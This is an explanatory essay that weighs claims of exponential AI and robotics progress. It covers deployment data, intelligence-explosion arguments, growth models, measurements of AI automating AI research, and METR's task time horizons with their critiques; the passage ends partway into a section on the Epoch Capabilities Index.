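# Are AI and Robotics Advancing Exponentially? What Deployment Data Show and How to Test the Claim

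## What is claimed, and what counts as deployment

Company heads, investors and some researchers often claim that artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics are advancing exponentially, and a number of them conclude that superintelligence is only a few years away. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It goes further than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, call superintelligence incoherent as people usually conceive it. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did.

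Much of the disagreement arises because people use "exponential" to describe three different things: what AI systems can do, how much people use them, and how much the economy changes as a result.

### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage each period, so it always takes the same time to double. If it starts at x₀ and has a doubling time of T, its value after time t is x₀ × 2^(t/T).

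Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the example of something that doubles every six months in a mid-2025 talk transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). Two years before it reaches a goal, it is only one-sixteenth of the way there. Four doublings then take it from 1/16 to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so it covers half the distance in the last six months. An observer at the one-sixteenth mark who assumed that each half-year would add the same amount as the one before (1/32 of the goal) would expect to wait another fifteen years.

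On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1/16 to 1/8 takes up as much room as the step from 1/2 to 1. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, which makes it easier to recognise. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line bends downward, growth has become slower than exponential, even if the same figures still rise steeply on a linear scale.

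Amodei's example takes for granted that we know where the goal lies and that the doubling will last until then. Exponential growth can also be slow. An economy that grows by 2% a year grows exponentially, with a doubling time of 35 years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a prominent sceptic, directed the AI laboratory at MIT and co-founded the company that became iRobot. His rule of thumb in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (2025) is that it takes ten years or more to get from a laboratory demonstration to a robot that works 99.9% of the time, and another decade to add each further nine. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% cuts failures tenfold, and a tenfold cut per decade is a halving about every three years, which is also exponential improvement.

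### Three claims that can come apart

The claim about capability concerns what a system can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Researchers measure capability mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that they can compare systems with one another and from year to year. A good score is evidence of capability, but it does not by itself show that a system is useful outside the test. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, and gives little weight to the skills of a practising lawyer, which are much harder to mark. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), a paper on AI in education, healthcare and software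 engineering, uses the term "proxy displacement" for the mistake of treating a convenient score as a valid measure of something complex without evidence that it is one.

The claim about use concerns deployment, and the claim about economic effect concerns output, productivity, wages and employment. Any of the three claims can be true while the others are false. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, but this had no visible effect on the wider economy. A product could stop improving and still keep doubling its users for years. A technology that has hardly changed can start to have economic effects late, as electric motors did once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around them.

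In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei on why better models had not yet transformed more of the economy. Amodei described one fast exponential in what the models can do and another, "downstream of that", in their spread through the economy. He was much surer of the first. He thought that even if AI matching a "country of geniuses in a data center" arrived within a year or two, trillions of dollars in revenue might take another one or two years, or possibly five. He cited Anthropic's sales, which had grown about tenfold a year, as evidence of fast spread, but added that this growth could not continue forever. Sales growth suggests that customers find a product worth paying for, but it is a poor measure of economic effect, because a company can grow tenfold from a small base while national output barely changes.

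In robotics, people tend to combine several claims of exponential progress. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, told Patel in another interview that digital intelligence, AI chips and electromechanical dexterity are all improving exponentially, and that a robot's usefulness is roughly the product of the three. If each factor doubled every year, the product would grow eightfold a year and double every four months. But multiplying them is an assumption. A robot with excellent software and a clumsy hand may be no good for most jobs, in which case its usefulness would improve only as fast as the hand does. Musk said the hand is harder electromechanically than everything else in the robot combined.

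Musk then moved from what a robot can do to how many there will be, since robots could build more robots. He was more cautious about this second claim, which concerns production. He said factory output always follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a period of exponential growth, and then a levelling off.

### What slow uptake and high shipments can show

If capability and use are separate, slow deployment cannot by itself refute fast progress in the laboratory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasting, lists the reasons given for expecting slow diffusion: regulators have to approve products, someone has to carry the liability, organisations have to change how they work, and infrastructure has to be in place. These delays apply at any level of capability, so slow uptake is to be expected whether or not AI is improving quickly.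 Those who expect rapid diffusion answer that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and that future systems might remove the obstacles to their own adoption. The ChatGPT figure is for a chatbot that anyone with a browser could try. The second argument concerns systems that do not yet exist, so today's adoption figures cannot confirm it or rule it out.

Patel made a sharper objection to Amodei, that people can use diffusion to excuse whatever the models cannot do. Firms hire people all the time, and pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages, even though hiring is slow and risky. An AI system can read a company's files in minutes, and a firm that has found a good one can run more copies. If such systems could do the work, Patel argued, adopting them should be easier than hiring people. Amodei replied that even a good product faces real obstacles. Lawyers and security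 teams have to approve it, managers have to justify the cost, and somebody has to plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. He also agreed that the "country of geniuses" kind of AI did not yet exist, and said that everyone in Washington would know if it did.

Patel's objection is strongest against the boldest version of the capability claim. The closer a system comes to doing whatever a new employee could do, the harder it is to blame slow uptake on paperwork, because firms already know how to absorb new employees. The objection is much weaker against a system that does only part of a job, since someone must still rearrange the rest of the job around it. The best evidence comes from firms that have already granted the permissions and trained their staff. If they still get little work out of the system, the most likely explanation is that it is not good enough.

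The opposite mistake is to treat large numbers of machines as proof of useful work. Musk told Patel that Tesla would need to put at least 10,000 Optimus robots, and perhaps 20,000 to 30,000, into an "Optimus Academy", where they would practise tasks and generate training data. He said this was because Tesla's cars collect data from ordinary driving and humanoid robots have no equivalent. The plan may well be sensible, but every robot in the academy would count as a robot built, and none would be doing a customer's work. A university that buys a humanoid for research adds to shipments in the same way. To judge whether robots are useful, one would want to know how many hours they spend on the intended task, how often they fail, how many people stand by to help them, and whether buyers order more.

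A company can release a software feature to a billion devices overnight, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption means use, which takes longer because people have to change their habits and workflows. They also consider how intensively people use a tool. A person who opens a chatbot once a month and a person who works with one all day each count as one user.

### From demonstration to economic effect

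Bengio and colleagues define deployment as putting a system into operational use and making it available to users. This definition suits safety work, because risks can begin on the day of release. A test of usefulness needs a stricter definition: regular use of a system for its intended work, outside the laboratory, by people who did not build it. Several steps separate a first laboratory success from a change in the economy, and a technology can stall at any of them.

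| Step | What has happened | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The builders have made the system do the task under conditions they control | How often it fails, and whether it works without them |
| Pilot | A customer is trying it on a small scale, often with the builders' help | Whether the customer would keep it and pay for it |
| Paid service | Customers pay for it and use it regularly for real work | Whether their payments cover the cost |
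| Viable service | Payments cover the full cost, including human helpers, without special subsidy | How many other customers and places it would suit |
| Economy-wide effect | Enough organisations have changed how they work to move national statistics | How much of the change is due to this technology |

Deployment in the strict sense normally begins with paid service. A free chatbot that people rely on every day also qualifies, although payment is better evidence that the use is worth something. The next step, economically viable deployment, is harder for outsiders to confirm, because a company can sell below cost for years while investors cover the losses, and can keep remote staff in the background to rescue machines that get stuck.

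Demonstrations hide even more, including the human help a system needs. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks warns of people who promise to change the world in two years with a laboratory demo that barely works and has PhD students "baby-sitting it behind the scenes". He advises laughing, but a less dismissive response would be to ask what the students were doing, since the help a system needs in a demonstration is a rough guide to the work that remains.

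Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process differently, into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption spreads. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* give the AI code editor as an example of a product, and people using AI to make simple apps as an example of early adoption. The stages also feed back into one another, because developers learn from users what to fix. That learning has to go slowly where errors are dangerous, which is a large part of why Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades.

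### Brooks's four time scales

In his August essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) discusses how long each stage on the way to deployment takes. He argues that forecasters go wrong because they jump from one time scale to another without noticing.

Brooks writes that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid laboratory demonstrations, and some take far longer. He counts about sixty years for neural networks, the technique behind current AI. The first mathematical models of neurons appeared in 1943, but the kind of artificial neuron still in use became established only in 1960. Deep learning overtook older methods of labelling images in 2012, and today's large language models came about a decade later. Once an idea works, there is often a "gold rush", with a major improvement every six months or so. Hype follows a separate timeline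 and has no fixed length. Brooks gives the example of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for one, and a year later such advertisements were hard to avoid.

Deployment at scale comes next and takes twenty years or more, even for software, which costs nothing to copy. Hardware takes longer, and Brooks gives self-driving cars as an example. Reshaping the economy takes the longest. Brooks says electrification, air transport and container shipping each needed more than fifty years of continuous deployment at scale to do so.

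His software example is Linux, the free operating system. Its ancestor, Unix, began at Bell Labs in 1969, and companies were selling versions of it about fifteen years later. Work on Linux started in 1991. Within five years every graduate student in computer science had heard of it, yet Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Today it runs most of the servers behind online services and billions of mobile devices. The example shows that a product can be free, good and famous among experts long before it is widely used. It is less precise as a measure of how long adoption takes, because the delay is 21 years counting from 1991 but 43 counting from the start of Unix. Microsoft also sold a rival system, Windows, so it had more reason than most companies to delay adopting Linux.

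The rest of the scheme is similarly loose. Brooks bases his durations on long experience and cases he picked himself, and he does not count how many technologies went faster. When a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, he answered that there was no reason to think this time was different, which repeats his position without adding evidence. ChatGPT's uptake in its first two months seems to conflict with a rule of twenty years for software. He could fairly respond that trying a chatbot is different from rebuilding a business around it, and that he was describing how long the rebuilding takes.

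His point about jumping between time scales survives these doubts. A person who watches models improve every six months and expects hospitals or factories to change at that rate is mistaking the pace of the gold rush for the pace of deployment. A critic can make the opposite mistake by seeing few robots on the street and concluding that nothing is happening in the laboratory. Amodei allows perhaps five years between very powerful AI and trillions in revenue, while Brooks allows more than fifty for a technology to reshape the economy. These periods don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap between them is wide enough that dated evidence can inform the disagreement.

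Such evidence comes in three main forms. Track records compare dated predictions by forecasters, including Brooks, with what happened. Adoption curves plot the share of potential users who use a technology over time, which shows whether use is growing by a constant percentage. Benchmark-to-deployment lags are the times between when a system passes a test of some work and when it is routinely used for that work. If these lags are shrinking, the past is a poorer guide to the future than Brooks believes.

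## The argument that progress accelerates toward superintelligence

Exponential growth can be slow, so people who expect superintelligence within a few years usually also argue that the growth rate will rise, because intelligent machines can help build more intelligent ones. This idea is much older than today's AI.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make,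 provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician Vernor Vinge quotes this passage in *Technological Singularity*. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument does not depend on it.

Good's argument is weakest in its claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His definition guarantees that the machine can design a better one, but not how much better or how quickly. Suppose the first redesign adds ten units of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Every machine improves on its predecessor, yet the total gain never reaches twenty units. An explosion requires each gain in intelligence to improve the machine's design ability by more than the remaining design problems get harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on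 AI risk, treats Good's argument as a question about "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a mind gains by using the intelligence it already has.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) argues more broadly that technological progress accelerates even before an ultraintelligent machine exists. It treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which each stage supplies better tools for the next. For example, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. People also invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which adds a second feedback. In this account, any single method follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but a new method then takes over and growth continues.

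His main evidence is the computing speed that $1,000 could buy, which he plotted for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Over that time electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally integrated circuits. He saw Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, as only the fifth stage in this series. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

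Kurzweil also gives a small mathematical model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a dollar buys. V is proportional to W, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V, so dW/dt = k·W for some constant k, which gives ordinary exponential growth. He then adds spending on computing, N, which itself grows exponentially. The equation becomes dW/dt = k·N·W, and now the percentage growth rate rises exponentially too. This is "double exponential" growth. (Kurzweil's own algebra goes wrong here, since his final formula grows more slowly than a double exponential, but the equation he starts from does have one as its solution.)

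Critics say that exponential growth always runs out of resources, like rabbits that multiply in a new habitat until they have eaten the food. Kurzweil answers that technological growth depends mainly on earlier technology and human ingenuity, and that the physical limits of matter and energy will not constrain it this century. His answer does not address spending on computers, which is N in his model. Growth in the model is faster than exponential only because N keeps growing exponentially, and spending on computers cannot outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

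### What the growth equation predicts

A single equation captures the disagreement about feedback:

dA/dt = c·A^p

Here A is the level of a technology, c is a positive constant, and p measures how strongly the present level helps produce the next improvement. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c·A^(p−1). There are three cases.

If p is 1, the growth rate stays at c and A grows exponentially, with a doubling time of about 0.69/c. If p is below 1, A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. With p = 1/2, A eventually grows roughly as the square of time. If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with A, and under the equation A reaches infinity at a finite time, 1/[(p−1)·c·A₀^(p−1)], where A₀ is the starting level. No real quantity can become infinite, so some limit must slow growth before then, but growth could be extremely fast until that happens.

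In each case, every doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results when the first doubling takes one year.

| p | Length of the first four doublings, in years | On a logarithmic scale | If nothing intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83 | Bends downward | Growth continues at an ever lower percentage |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Straight line | The doubling time never changes |
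| 1.1 | 1, 0.93, 0.87, 0.81 | Bends upward slightly | Infinite after about 15 years |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Bends upward sharply | Infinite after 2 years |

Good's explosion requires p above 1. Kurzweil's simple model has p equal to 1, and his fuller model accelerates because spending increases c. He says growth rates remain finite, so his "singularity" is a period of change too fast for people to follow. Over a few years, a double exponential and an explosion with p slightly above 1 would be very hard to tell apart, and measurement error could make either look like a plain exponential.

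The estimate of p also depends on the choice of units. Transistors on a chip are easy to count, but a benchmark score has no natural unit. The logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows linearly, so if someone measures the same progress by its logarithm, p appears to be 0. An estimate of p for "intelligence" therefore means little unless the scale measures something people care about, such as how much research a system can do.

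### Milestones and the rising cost of ideas

Kurzweil's wider claim, that the overall pace of technical progress doubles every decade, depends on counting major events such as the first cells, the wheel and the World Wide Web. The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose list of milestones Kurzweil used in a later book, objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that such milestones reflect what their compilers chose to include. People remember recent events in more detail, so the lists become crowded towards the present. Modis had fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to thirteen lists in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). He preferred the S-curve, on which the rate of change had already peaked.

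Kurzweil replied by combining lists from many compilers, which reduces the influence of any one person's taste but does not remove a bias they all share. The computing data are a better reply, because calculations per dollar do not depend on anyone's view of what counts as a milestone.

Even there, steady growth can depend on increasing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, meaning progress per researcher, fell by about 7% a year.

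In their figures, chip density doubled about 21 times over the period, at a fairly steady rate, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore needed about 15% more effort than the last. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling would have taken about 15% longer than the last, which gives a rough value of 0.8 for p. On this evidence, better chips did help to produce better chips, but not enough to sustain exponential growth without a growing number of researchers.

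A defender of Kurzweil can say that he predicted the extra investment, and that a study of one chip technology misses the new methods that eventually replace it. The second point is weaker against the economists' results for the whole American economy, which include new technologies. They found that research productivity across the economy was halving about every 13 years. At that rate, if output per unit of input takes 40 years to double, each doubling needs about eight times the research effort of the one before.

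The best reply uses the same figures. Growth in human research effort is limited by how many people a society can train and pay, but AI researchers would be software, and a company could run more copies. If AI research resembled chip research, each doubling of AI ability would only have to raise effective research effort by 15% to keep growth exponential. A larger increase would push p above 1. The requirement would be far higher if AI research resembled research across the whole economy, and nobody knows which comparison is closer.

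### AI doing AI research

The modern argument requires only that AI systems take over enough of the work of improving AI, not that they surpass people at everything. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score on that test fifteen months later. Anthropic also compared the next steps chosen by Claude, its AI model, with those chosen by its own researchers at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice held up against the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

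Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

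The jump is striking, but a company's model graded its own role. Part of the rise may also come from the threshold, since a modest improvement could have pushed many tasks over together if they stood just below "led" in February. A 26% share of tasks does not mean that research goes 26% faster. If those tasks had once taken 26% of the total time and now took none, and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be smaller, because supervising Claude takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with the other tasks. The *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* review suggests that planners rethink longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

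Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculates from this that researchers became more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

METR later spent eleven weeks studying the question at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different analytical choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration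 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in reasoning. AI agents were then too weak to have caused that acceleration. Anthropic's models began to improve faster only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have adopted the same training method later. METR allows that other factors probably mattered in late 2025, but thinks AI assistance accounts for most of the acceleration now.

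The next year or two should help distinguish these explanations. A new training method would speed up progress once, and progress would then continue steadily at the higher rate. If AI assistance is the cause and the feedback loop is strong, progress should keep accelerating as the assistants improve. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a single doubling of speed is too little evidence to establish that the acceleration compounds.

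### A loop inside the laboratory, and its limits

This loop could run with very little public deployment. An AI company can give an unreleased model to its own researchers without waiting for customers to approve it, regulators to license it or hospitals to reorganise around it. Such use is not deployment in the strict sense, since the users work for the company that built the system. The long delays Brooks describes between demonstration and widespread use therefore do not rule out rapid acceleration inside a laboratory.

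The loop still needs chips, electricity and experiments. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the intelligence explosion, divides the loop into three links in *Updates from METR report* (2026): better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He reads METR's results as strong evidence for the first link but is more cautious about the second. A twofold speed-up without a compute shortage counts against economists who expected an immediate bottleneck, but one could still appear later. Some methods may also work only in very large models, and researchers cannot discover those methods without more computing power.

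The time needed for experiments could limit how much even excellent AI researchers speed up a project. If experiments take 40% of a project's time, making everything else instantaneous would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. Choosing better experiments would raise that limit. If an AI system could learn as much from half as much experimenting, the experiments would take 20% of the original time, and the project could be up to five times as fast.

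Scarce compute therefore need not stop the loop early if AI systems become good at choosing experiments. Claude has become better at choosing next steps at Anthropic, which suggests some progress, but it is not known how much compute, if any, a score of 64% saves. Large training runs would still need a lot of compute, however well the experiments were chosen.

Benjamin Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that rising revenue pays for more compute, which keeps the acceleration going. A company without enough paying customers has to rely on investors, who cannot keep increasing their stakes tenfold. Three tenfold increases would raise annual spending from $1 billion to $1 trillion, close to 1% of world output. Beyond that point, most further gains would have to come from better ideas, unless AI had already made the economy much larger.

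## Measurements of AI capability over time

To show that AI progress is exponential, or that it is speeding up, researchers need a measure they can follow for years. Most benchmarks reach their ceiling too quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%. Since 2024, the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model can't legitimately score much higher. MMLU scores therefore level off even if the models keep improving.

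METR tried to solve this problem by measuring how long each task takes a skilled person. This puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on the same scale.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that METR predicts the model will complete successfully half the time. It does not measure how long the AI works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

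The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single programming steps that take a person seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take a person between about a minute and around 30 hours. One nine-minute task in this group was to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The last seven were machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each.

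METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and security to do the tasks against the clock. For each task it took the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary one. Each AI model then attempted every task several times with the tools it needed, and a program marked the results. Finally, METR fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. If a task takes people time t, the model's chance of success is

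P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t.

For an imaginary model with h = 60 minutes and β = 1, P is 50% on a one-hour task, where t/h is 1. On a 15-minute task, t/h is 1/4, so P is 1/1.25, or 80%. On a four-hour task, P is 1/5, or 20%. The horizon at any success rate P is h × (1/P − 1)^(1/β), which gives 15 minutes at 80% and 36 seconds at 99%. A model with a one-hour horizon may therefore need someone to check nearly everything it does. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

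A 50% success rate at a given task length can average tasks the model always solves with tasks it never solves. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would not have helped on many of its failures.

### Results since 2019

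METR plots each horizon on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date. It does not use the dates to fit the curves, so the method does not force the points onto a straight line. In the March 2025 paper, the points for 13 leading models released since 2019 still lay close to one. The horizon had doubled about every seven months, reaching about 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 of the models. The doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months, but for models released since 2023 it was about 130 days, down from 165 on the old suite. The two calculations used mostly the same models, but the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Changing the tasks therefore shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

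In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That is about a third of one doubling, and the horizon had doubled more than six times since GPT-4, so the doubling time stayed at roughly 130 days. Lee's article, published after the correction, gives these rounded figures:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
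|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6. Such differences greatly affect forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and predicted a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon doubles every 130 days starting from Opus 4.6, it would reach that length in mid-2027.

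### When the tasks ran out

The figure for Opus 4.6 is much less certain than the earlier ones, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. To measure a model, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest in the suite. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain because they are more often estimated than measured, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had timed people on only 5 of the January suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Its later analysis suggests that four-fifths of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too long, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models'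 horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any effect between no change and a 60% reduction.

A model's estimated time horizon also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to its results. As an experiment, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improvement lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve fell more steeply without a few careless failures on easy tasks.

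These errors are large for any one model but small compared with the growth since 2019. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 4 hours, it would be about seven months behind its published position on a trend that doubles every 130 days. The errors cast much more doubt on claims that progress has sped up recently, because those claims depend on the last few data points.

On 8 May 2026, METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour to attempt tasks, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers could leave their jobs for a month to attempt one.

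*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes new measurements that METR published on 20 November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days). If horizons had doubled every 130 days starting from Opus 4.6, they would have reached 40 hours in September, so a week-long horizon in the autumn roughly fits the earlier trend.

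The update also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

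### What human time leaves out

METR's standard tasks are much more clearly defined than most jobs. Each has complete instructions and a clear test of success, and none requires consulting a colleague or working out what a client wants. METR has found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

How long a task takes a person also depends on how well they know the software. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repairs to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR's horizons refer to the time needed by capable newcomers like these contractors. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, 12 hours of a contractor's work would take someone who knew the software well between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours.

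These objections concern how long the horizon is more than how fast it grows. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. If messiness always cut the horizon to a tenth, the horizon would still double in the same amount of time.

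Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI's horizons in real work are shorter than benchmarks suggest and are growing more slowly. For the same models, horizons at 80% success extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for AI's work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

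Part of the gap may come from whose working time was used to measure the tasks. If the companies used their own experienced staff, a factor of 5 to 18 would be unsurprising. Naam also compares the internal figures with projected horizons, not ones that METR measured directly. Neither point explains why the internal horizon should grow more slowly. The record covers only a few months at one company, but it is the right kind of evidence for testing whether METR's trend holds for ordinary work.

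In fitting its curve, METR also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a flexible one and estimated its shape from which systems had solved which tasks. They found that difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but barely at all between about 2 and 30 minutes.

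A system that can do half of the three-minute tasks can therefore do nearly half of the thirty-minute ones, and needs only a small improvement to reach half. Doing half of the five-hour tasks, another tenfold increase in length, takes far more improvement. The flexible version also predicted results better on tasks left out of the fitting, so the flat stretch is unlikely to be just a result of using a more complicated curve.

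Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, the rescaled results almost matched METR's horizons. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of which models are better at its tasks, and by how much on its statistical scale, even where the minutes on the axis are misleading. The tasks they studied take up to 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty rises steadily with task length beyond that. Another stretch where difficulty barely rises would let horizons jump after a modest improvement, while a steep rise would make real progress look like a stall.

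### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI gets around saturation by joining many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the known scores.

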